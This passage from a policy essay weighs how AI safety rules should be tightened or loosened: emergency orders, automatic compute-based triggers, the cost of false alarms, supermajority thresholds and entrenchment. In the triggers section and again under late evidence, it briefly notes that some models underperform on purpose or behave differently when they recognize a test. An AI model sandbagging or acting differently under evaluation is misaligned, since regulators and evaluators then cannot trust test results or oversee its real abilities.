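This reverses the usual order, in which the public comments before a rule takes effect. The 180 days are tight but workable. California's ordinary process requires a 45-day comment period and gives a state office 30 working days to review the final rule. That leaves about three months for drafting and answering comments.

Another clause weakens the procedure by giving newly covered companies 90 days to comply. If the commission lowered the threshold because a smaller company had built something dangerous, that company would be exempt from the new duties for half the time the emergency revision was in force.

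In more urgent cases, the commission could issue an emergency order against a company at once, on substantial evidence of a "clear and present danger" of catastrophic harm or an imminent loss of human control. The order would last 14 days, plus up to 60 more after a hearing, and the company could get a judge to hear its case within 72 hours.

There is a gap between these emergency powers and the yearly reviews. The commission could delay a company's next model if a competitor had shown that better precautions were feasible, but it could not delay every company at once. If nobody yet knew how to control a hazard, no company could have shown better precautions, so all of them could go ahead unless the evidence was strong enough for an emergency order.

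US courts have blocked several emergency workplace safety rules. Since 1970, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has been able to issue a temporary standard without prior comment if workers face a grave danger, and it should replace the standard with a permanent one within six months. It used this power nine times before the Covid-19 pandemic. Courts blocked four of those standards completely and a fifth in part. The blocked standards included a stricter limit on asbestos in 1984. Skipping the comment period lets a regulator act faster, but it also gives challengers an argument they would not have against an ordinary rule, which raises the risk that a court will block the standard.

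### Automatic triggers

A law can also tighten safeguards automatically, without a vote. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows this idea from bank regulation, where banks that take larger risks must hold more capital. The proposal covers AI systems that developers use inside their own companies, often before anyone outside sees them. Safeguards such as isolating a system from the network, limiting its tools or requiring an independent audit would become stricter as certain measurements rose.

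One of the measurements multiplies a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many other systems it can affect. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations and scores it 0.5 for independence and 0.2 for reach, which gives 10^25. If the developer then connects the model to its main code base and its reach rises to 0.8, the result quadruples to 4 × 10^25, and stricter safeguards apply without a meeting.

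Mehta would normally base the requirements on averages over weeks or months, because companies can time their behavior around a fixed line. But if a model crossed a danger threshold that officials had announced in advance, the safeguards would tighten immediately. They would also relax when progress slowed. Mehta argues that rules that visibly relax are more likely to survive a change of government than ones that only tighten.

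A trigger works only if someone foresees the hazard well enough to write down how to measure it. One tied to hacking skill would not respond to a model that was unusually good at persuading its users. Companies also have a reason to keep the measurements low, for example by understating a model's reach, and some models do worse on purpose when they recognize a test. Mehta recommends standard scoring tables, outside audits and penalties for false reports. These steps would help stop companies from underreporting but would do less about models that hide their abilities.

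### What a false alarm costs

Any procedure that speeds up the response to a real hazard also makes it easier to act on a false alarm, and each of the three remedies fails in a different way.

Requiring a later vote to confirm emergency rules limits how long a mistake lasts. Suppose a warning is false, and each of seven commissioners has a 30 percent chance of believing it. The chance that at least four believe it is 13 percent. If six months of further evidence cut each member's chance to 10 percent, the chance that at least four vote to confirm the rule is about 0.3 percent. So nearly every mistaken rule would disappear after 180 days, and under Oldham's measure newly covered companies would not have had to comply for the first 90. The calculation assumes that members can admit an error, which is often hard for people who have publicly declared an emergency. The measure also sets no limit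 on declaring the same emergency again.

**Automatic triggers** act on every measurement, including wrong ones. If a test wrongly indicates danger 2 percent of the time, and a developer tests 50 versions of its models in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Repeating the test would remove most random errors, but not a flaw that every run shares, such as the setup error in Zero Energy. AISI could explain that error to human readers and still conclude that the result was serious, but a trigger would have responded only to the models' success.

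**Delegated technical updates** are the least likely of the three to respond to a false alarm, because the regulator consults experts and has months to find the mistake, but they are the hardest to undo. An EU delegated act has no expiry date, and it stays in force even if Parliament withdraws the Commission's power to make more. Correcting it requires either a new law or another delegated act, which allows up to six months for objections.

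A drafter can combine a trigger with an emergency rule, so that the test result starts a short restriction and a vote decides whether to keep it. If such a law had covered the two models that AISI tested, it might have limited outside access to them for 30 days from December 1. AISI could then have corrected the setup error and rerun the test before a vote on the corrected result. If the alarm had been false, users would have had limited access to both models for a month unnecessarily.

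## Whether tightening should need more votes than loosening

A commission can restrict something harmless or fail to restrict something dangerous. Requiring five of seven votes to tighten a rule but only four to loosen it makes sense if needless restriction is the mistake more worth guarding against, or if there is some other reason to treat tightening and loosening differently.

### The case for making tightening harder

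Many people start from the idea that people may do as they like until the state shows a good reason to stop them. NetChoice, testifying in support of New Hampshire's right-to-compute bill, said the state should have no "blank check to stifle innovation". *Rules for Robots*, Broughel's paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, turns this idea into a procedure in which a regulator should prove that a problem exists beyond a few anecdotes, find its cause, and compare several remedies, including doing nothing. Broughel also defends a "presumption of liberty" when prevention and a market response would cost about the same.

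But a burden of proof determines who must give reasons, and it can be imposed without changing how many people must vote to accept them. Four commissioners could follow Broughel's whole procedure and publish their evidence. A defender of the asymmetry might answer that criminal trials combine a heavy burden of proof with a demanding vote. However, the crime is still illegal after an acquittal, whereas a failed vote on a safety rule leaves the dangerous conduct legal for everyone.

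Broughel also sorts the future of advanced AI into eight scenarios. Relying on markets and resilience is best in four of them, and either that or prevention might be best in the other four. But in the first four, advanced AI is impossible or harmless, or no preventive policy would work, so the count is little evidence about cases in which a rule could help.

#### Rules that pile up

Another argument is that governments add rules more often than they remove them, so adding rules should be harder. *Regulatory Accumulation, Business Dynamism and Economic Growth in Canada* (2025), a Statistics Canada study, counts about 234,000 federal requirements in 2006 and 321,000 in 2021, a rise of 2.1 percent a year. It associates the increase with a 1.7 percentage point reduction in business-sector economic growth and with weaker investment, especially by small firms.

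*The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto, 2020) uses a model of economic growth to estimate how federal rules affected 22 US industries between 1977 and 2012. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group that commissioned the work, estimates that the rules have slowed growth by 0.8 percentage points a year since 1980. By that estimate, the economy was $4 trillion smaller in 2012 than it could have been.

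These figures are weaker than they look, partly because counting requirements doesn't measure how strict they are. The Canadian study notes that airlines faced a growing number of safety and customer-service rules while starting an airline became easier. The study also acknowledges that it leaves out the benefits of regulation. Another American estimate put the loss at about $39 trillion, nearly ten times the Mercatus figure, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the method.

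The best evidence may come from British Columbia, which in 2001 adopted a regulatory budget, a limit on the total burden of its rules. *Regulation and Economic Growth* (Coffey and McLaughlin, 2022) found that the province's growth rate then rose by about 25 percent relative to the rest of Canada. But the province had just had a decade of poor growth, so some recovery was likely anyway, and its new government also cut income taxes.

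Even if old rules cost as much as these studies estimate, a higher threshold for new ones wouldn't remove any of them. A regulatory budget would at least push regulators to cut old rules.

The law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, two of the best-known American defenders of supermajority rules, supported them for spending but rejected them for regulation. In *Still a solution* (McGinnis and Rappaport 1999), a reply to critics, they argued that a supermajority for regulatory laws would also block laws that deregulate. Exempting those laws wouldn't solve the problem, because almost any law that deregulates an industry also imposes some new obligations.

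#### Powers that officials could abuse

In Law & Liberty's *Preventing Minority Rule by the Administrative State*, McGinnis later suggested that Congress require multi-member agencies to adopt burdensome new rules by supermajority, so that commissioners from the party opposing the president have to agree. On a commission split four to three between the parties, a five-vote requirement stops the president's appointees from adopting a new rule on their own to punish a hostile company. Broughel adds that licensing tends to protect established firms from small competitors and open-source projects, and that a worldwide system for policing AI could become a tyranny.

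The same four appointees could also exempt a friendly company from an existing rule. If the other party's consent is a safeguard against favoritism, the commission needs it for loosening too. A threshold for general rules also doesn't prevent officials from abusing their power in individual cases, by refusing one license or inspecting one company repeatedly.

The proposed Regulation Freedom Amendment would make it harder both to tighten and to loosen rules. If a quarter of either chamber of Congress (109 representatives or 25 senators) objected to a proposed federal regulation, the regulation would need a majority vote in both chambers. Law & Liberty's *Supermajority Rules, Submajority Rules, and the Regulation Freedom Amendment* notes that progressives could use this against deregulation as easily as conservatives could use it against new rules. It also warns that Congress might have to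 vote on far more regulations than it has time for.

#### Losing a race

The fourth argument is that if a strict rule delays American developers by six months, China may take the lead and keep it. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes each step. Abiri argues that leads don't last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. Well-designed rules needn't slow companies much, and clear ones can attract investment. And a country that wins by removing safeguards becomes less secure, because removing them makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier now and biological weapons easier later, and eventually leaves everyone with systems nobody can control.

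The point about short leads is good but not decisive. AI already does a growing share of the work of building better AI, so a lead of a few months might compound. The claim that rules can help innovation rests largely on research into environmental standards, which often gave companies years to adapt.

The argument from competition also doesn't support unequal votes very well, because some restrictions protect a lead. One example is a duty to guard a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft by foreign governments. Requiring an extra vote for any new restriction would make that duty harder to impose too.

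### The case against

Opponents of making AI rules easier to loosen than to tighten worry about irreversible harm. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and regulators can't recall the copies by banning them later. A regulator that delays publication can still allow it next month. Broughel grants that society may get only one chance to respond to an existential danger, and that extreme measures can make sense in that case.

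Delay can also do permanent harm. Broughel's example is golden rice, which scientists engineered to produce beta-carotene, a source of vitamin A. European rules on genetically modified crops delayed it, and later approval can't restore the sight of a child who went blind from vitamin A deficiency. Needless delays and missed hazards can both do permanent harm, so irreversibility doesn't settle which is worse in general. It does favor caution about steps that close off later choices, such as releasing a model's weights. For those steps, a drafter might reasonably require more votes to loosen a rule than to tighten it.

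Evidence of danger also tends to arrive late. Critics of OpenAI's chatbot measure in California made this point, and asbestos disease took decades to appear. Some AI models behave differently when they recognize a test, so problems may show up only after release. But evidence of safety comes late too. When a rule is too strict, the mistake can go unnoticed because nobody sees what the banned product would have done. A regulator can get some of that evidence by approving a product in stages. Late evidence is a reason to let simple majorities change rules in both directions.

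Industry also has an advantage in getting rules loosened, as John Coffee argued about banks. McGinnis and Rappaport gave a version of this argument as their main reason for leaving regulation out of their supermajority proposal. They argued that no organized group opposes most spending, because broad taxes pay for it, but a regulation often burdens a particular group, which will organize to fight it. Bad regulations are therefore already harder to pass than bad spending bills.

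Two of their critics, Lynn Baker and Samuel Dinkin, replied that interest groups more often support regulation than oppose it. Established firms do sometimes want rules that keep out competitors, but a supermajority requirement does little to stop such rules, because a fifth vote is fairly easy to find when the largest companies want a restriction. The requirement mostly stops restrictions that those companies oppose.

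The last objection is that unequal thresholds count people unequally. If tightening a rule takes five of seven votes, three opponents can defeat four supporters. Schwartzberg, in *Counting the Many*, argues that weighing judgments unequally fails to treat people with equal respect. One of her examples is a 2005 referendum in British Columbia, where a proposed new voting system won 57.7 percent of the vote and a majority in 77 of 79 districts but failed because it needed 60 percent.

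Rappaport replies in a Law & Liberty post that a voting procedure should be judged by its results. He compares a legislature that tends to overspend to people who know they tend to overeat and sensibly put obstacles between themselves and food. The law professor Eric Posner replies in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many* that clubs, companies and charities, which people join voluntarily, nearly all use supermajority rules. He also objects that Schwartzberg's own alternatives, such as two majority votes held some time apart, favor the status quo as well.

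These replies work better for ordinary supermajorities, which can protect either side, than for thresholds that make loosening easier than tightening. The overeating analogy also assumes that the rule-making body has a known tendency to overregulate. By December 2026, though, Congress hadn't passed any of the advanced AI bills it had been debating.

Schwartzberg allows exceptions for juries and for a narrow set of civil and political rights that protect people's ability to form judgments. Supporters of a right to compute could argue that computing belongs on that list because people use computers to speak and learn. That argument is plausible for a laptop but much less so for a company's training run.

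### What the costs of error imply

Probability theory can turn the disagreement about mistakes into a number of votes. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be true or false. Each of *n* members studies it independently and judges it correctly with probability *p*, and *k* of them conclude that the hazard is real.

With *p* = 0.7, a member is 7/3 times as likely to report a hazard when it exists as when it doesn't. Each "real" vote therefore multiplies the odds that the hazard is real by 7/3, and each "not real" vote divides them by 7/3. If three of seven members vote "real" and four vote "not real", all but one "not real" vote cancel out, so odds that started even become 3 to 7, a 30 percent chance that the hazard is real.

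Let *F* be the cost of a needless rule and *M* the cost of a missed hazard. Restricting is the better choice if the odds that the hazard is real, multiplied by *M*, are at least *F*. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) raised to the power 2*k* − *n*, because the votes on each side cancel. Taking logarithms gives the threshold:

*k* ≥ *n*/2 + ln(*F*/*M*) / (2 ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)))

With seven members and *p* = 0.7, if a needless rule does 1 unit of harm and a missed hazard does 10, the threshold is 3.5 − 1.36 = 2.14, so three votes are enough to restrict. Three "real" votes put the chance of a real hazard at 30 percent, so the expected harm is 0.3 × 10 = 3 from doing nothing and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from restricting. With only two such votes, the chance falls to about 7 percent. The expected harm is then 0.73 from doing nothing and 0.93 from restricting, so the commission should wait.

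If a needless rule does ten times as much harm as a missed hazard, the formula gives 3.5 + 1.36 = 4.86, or five votes. This is the formula's best support for requiring five votes to tighten a rule.

It also determines how many votes should remove the rule. If the rule is worth having whenever at least *k* members believe in the hazard, it should be removed when fewer than *k* do, which means at least *n* + 1 − *k* members think the hazard isn't real.

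| Which mistake costs more | Votes to adopt the rule | Votes to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A missed hazard, by ten times | 3 | 5 |
| Both cost the same | 4 | 4 |
| A needless rule, by ten times | 5 | 3 |

The relative harm of needless and missing rules can't by itself justify requiring five votes to tighten and four to loosen. Suppose four members think a hazard is real and three don't. With those thresholds, the commission couldn't adopt a rule against the hazard, but it also couldn't repeal one it already had. The evidence and the harms are the same in both cases, so one of the two outcomes must be a mistake. Someone who thinks needless rules are ten times as harmful as missing ones should want three members to be able to repeal a rule, which hardly anybody proposes.

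#### The cost of changing the rule

A drafter could justify requiring five votes to adopt a rule and four to lift it by counting the cost of starting the rule. Suppose either mistake costs 10, companies must spend 5 on equipment when the rule begins, and ending the rule costs nothing. With four members convinced, the chance of a real hazard is 70 percent, so the rule saves 7 and wastes 3 on average, and the gain of 4 doesn't cover the 5. With five convinced, the gain is about 8.5, so the rule is worth adopting. If the number convinced later falls to three, lifting the rule gains 4.

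This argument works for a rule's first adoption, but not for restoring it after a repeal. If companies keep the equipment after the repeal, they don't have to pay for it again, and four votes should be enough to restore the rule. If they scrap it, lifting the rule destroys something valuable, and the commission should be slower to lift it. The argument is also weak for rules that are cheap to start, such as a duty to report incidents.

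### When people dispute the costs

There is no agreed figure for *F*/*M*, but the formula gives the same threshold over a range of values. For seven members and *p* = 0.7, four votes is the right threshold as long as neither mistake is more than about 2.3 times as bad as the other. Five is right when a needless rule is between about 2.3 and 12.7 times as bad as failing to adopt a needed one.

The results are more sensitive to how often the members are right. If each is right only 60 percent of the time, as might happen soon after a discovery, a tenfold difference in costs gives a threshold of one vote in one direction and seven in the other. When the votes carry little information, the threshold depends almost entirely on the assumed costs.

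If missing a hazard is more than about 377 times as bad as adopting a needless rule, the formula absurdly implies that the commission should restrict even when all seven members think the warning is false. Broughel warns against letting a tiny chance of an enormous loss override every other consideration, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

Part of the trouble is the assumption that half of all warnings are true. If only one in a hundred is true, the starting odds are 1 to 99, which adds about 2.7 votes to the threshold. When a missed hazard is ten times as harmful as a needless rule, adopting a rule then takes five votes instead of three. So a person who worries about false alarms can support a five-vote threshold without thinking that needless rules are especially harmful, although the matching threshold for removing a rule is still three.

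Requiring a fifth vote because needless restrictions do harm may also count that harm twice. The formula assumes that members vote on whether the hazard is real, but real commissioners vote on whether to adopt the rule. A commissioner who worries about needless restrictions will already want stronger evidence before voting yes, so the higher threshold would count the same concern again.

If members agree about the hazard but disagree about how bad each kind of error would be, they are voting on values, and no formula can determine whose values should count for more. Simple majority, the neutral procedure in May's theorem, lets each new set of members apply their own view of those harms. A drafter who writes an estimate of *F*/*M* into the threshold imposes that estimate on later members, who may know much more about the hazard.

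### Whether a majority may bind later ones

An ordinary law binds later legislators only until they change it. An entrenched law is harder for them to change, and lawyers have long held that one legislature can't bind the next in this way. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) argues that American law should drop this principle.

Posner and Vermeule give the example of a law that bans bicycles from a park and adds that only a two-thirds vote can repeal the ban. A later majority might repeal the two-thirds clause first, so repealing that clause must also take a two-thirds vote. Lawmakers could still try to get around it, perhaps by declaring that two-wheeled vehicles made after 1900 aren't bicycles. Posner and Vermeule think courts and legislatures can handle such tricks, since they regularly have to spot evasions of ordinary laws.

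They give several reasons why a legislature might want this power. A government that can't easily refuse to repay its debts can borrow more cheaply. People can plan better when the law is predictable, and some subjects need more stability than others. An AI company deciding whether to build a data center could make the same argument for a permissive rule that later majorities can't easily tighten. But the argument is just as good for a strict rule, because an auditing firm would also invest more if it knew that mandatory audits would last.

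Posner and Vermeule also compare entrenchment with sunset clauses. Nearly everyone accepts that a legislature may decide in advance when its law will end, and Posner and Vermeule see no principled reason why it shouldn't also be able to make the law hard to repeal.

McGinnis and Rappaport replied that entrenchment would in effect let Congress amend the Constitution by simple majority. Law & Liberty's *Why a Majority of the Senate Can Change the Filibuster Rule* gives an example in which a bare Senate majority declares that tax changes need two-thirds of the votes and that changing this requirement needs three-quarters. If that were binding, 51 senators would have changed the country's fundamental law.

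*Symmetric Entrenchment* (Rappaport and McGinnis, 2003) sets out a strong presumption that a law should be hard to repeal only if it needed the same supermajority to pass, so a bare majority generally shouldn't be able to protect its own law from repeal. They argue that a measure with broad support is likely to be better than one that barely passes, which makes up for the danger of being stuck with it.

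Schwartzberg would reject even the symmetric version in most cases, because it still gives a minority a veto. The filibuster blocked civil rights bills for decades, and Schwartzberg argues that a minority veto helps powerful groups stop reform at least as often as it protects weak ones.

| View | Five votes to tighten and four to loosen, adopted by four votes | Five votes for any change, adopted by five votes |
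|---|---|---|
| Posner and Vermeule | Allowed, if there is a good reason for it | Allowed |
| Rappaport and McGinnis | Presumed undesirable | Presumed acceptable |
| Schwartzberg | Treats members unequally | Also treats members unequally, with few exceptions |

These scholars disagree mainly about what a voting rule is. Posner and Vermeule treat it as one more policy tool, which a legislature may choose to suit the subject. Rappaport and McGinnis think a special voting rule is legitimate only if the people who adopted it met the same standard. Schwartzberg thinks the result of a vote is made legitimate by giving each person's judgment equal weight.

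I find the symmetric test the most useful of the three for AI rules because people can apply it without agreeing on how bad each mistake is.

Drafters should be able to win the same support that they want to require of others. For example, anyone who wants to require five votes for every later tightening should be able to get five votes for that requirement now.

The importance of the dispute depends on whom the threshold binds. If Congress creates a commission and requires five votes to tighten a rule, the requirement binds only the commission, and Congress can change it with an ordinary law. California's voters can likewise change an initiative by simple majority, so the seven-eighths clause in Proposition 22 binds only the legislature. The strongest objections apply to a threshold in a constitution that is hard to amend.

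Banning formal entrenchment would also leave the functional kind untouched, and Levinson and Sachs call the case for policing only the first "uneasy".

### Whether a weak first rule helps a stronger one

Many AI laws so far require little more than published safety plans and incident reports. Some people who want much stricter rules support these laws as a first step. Others fear that they will take the place of stricter ones.

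A weak rule can help by producing evidence. If companies must publish test results, and employees can report dangers without losing their jobs, lawmakers are more likely to hear about a serious problem. A weak rule can also create an office with expert staff, which a later law can give more power. But legislators may feel they have dealt with AI and turn to something else. A weak bill also takes up campaigners' limited time, though this is a small drawback when no stronger bill is competing for it.

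The idea that small steps lead to larger ones has some basis in psychology. In a 1966 experiment, Californian homeowners who had agreed to display a small sign about safe driving were much more willing to accept a large, ugly one later. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. Beaman and colleagues pooled the research in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983) and found mixed evidence, with some studies showing the opposite effect. The experiments also tested how individuals respond to requests, so the results may not apply to legislatures, where parties, lobbyists and the calendar affect decisions.

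Some weak laws are soon strengthened, and others last for decades. California passed a modest chatbot law in 2025 and a much stronger one in 2026. The weak federal chemicals law of 1976, under which EPA lost its asbestos ban, stayed in place for 40 years. Neither example shows whether the first law affected what happened later. California's legislature had already passed a stricter chatbot bill in 2025, which the governor vetoed, so demand for strong rules existed before the weak law took effect.

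The voting model suggests one way a weak rule can make a stricter one harder to pass. When the commission's rule expired, a chair who preferred level 8 could get a stricter rule passed if the fallback was no rule than if it was a weak rule. A weak first rule limits the chair in the same way, and the chair is more limited when tightening takes five votes. The table shows the strictest rule that such a chair can get passed with one proposal when members prefer levels 2 to 8.

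| Votes needed to tighten | Starting from no rule (0) | Starting from a weak rule (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 8 | 6 |
| Five | 7 | 4 |

If tightening takes five votes, the chair needs the vote of the member who prefers a rule at 4. That member would rather have a rule at 7 than no rule, but once there is a rule at 3, they won't go beyond 4. *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* argues more generally that entrenchment blocks some changes and limits the rest to small steps.

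If tightening and loosening need the same majority, later votes bring the rule to 5, so a weak first rule does no lasting damage. If tightening takes five votes and loosening takes four, a rule that started at 7 falls back to 5, but one that rose from 3 to 4 stays at 4. The model leaves out any evidence the weak rule produces, which could lead members to prefer a stricter rule. Without such evidence, campaigners who accept a weak rule and a higher threshold for strengthening it may be stuck with something close to that rule.
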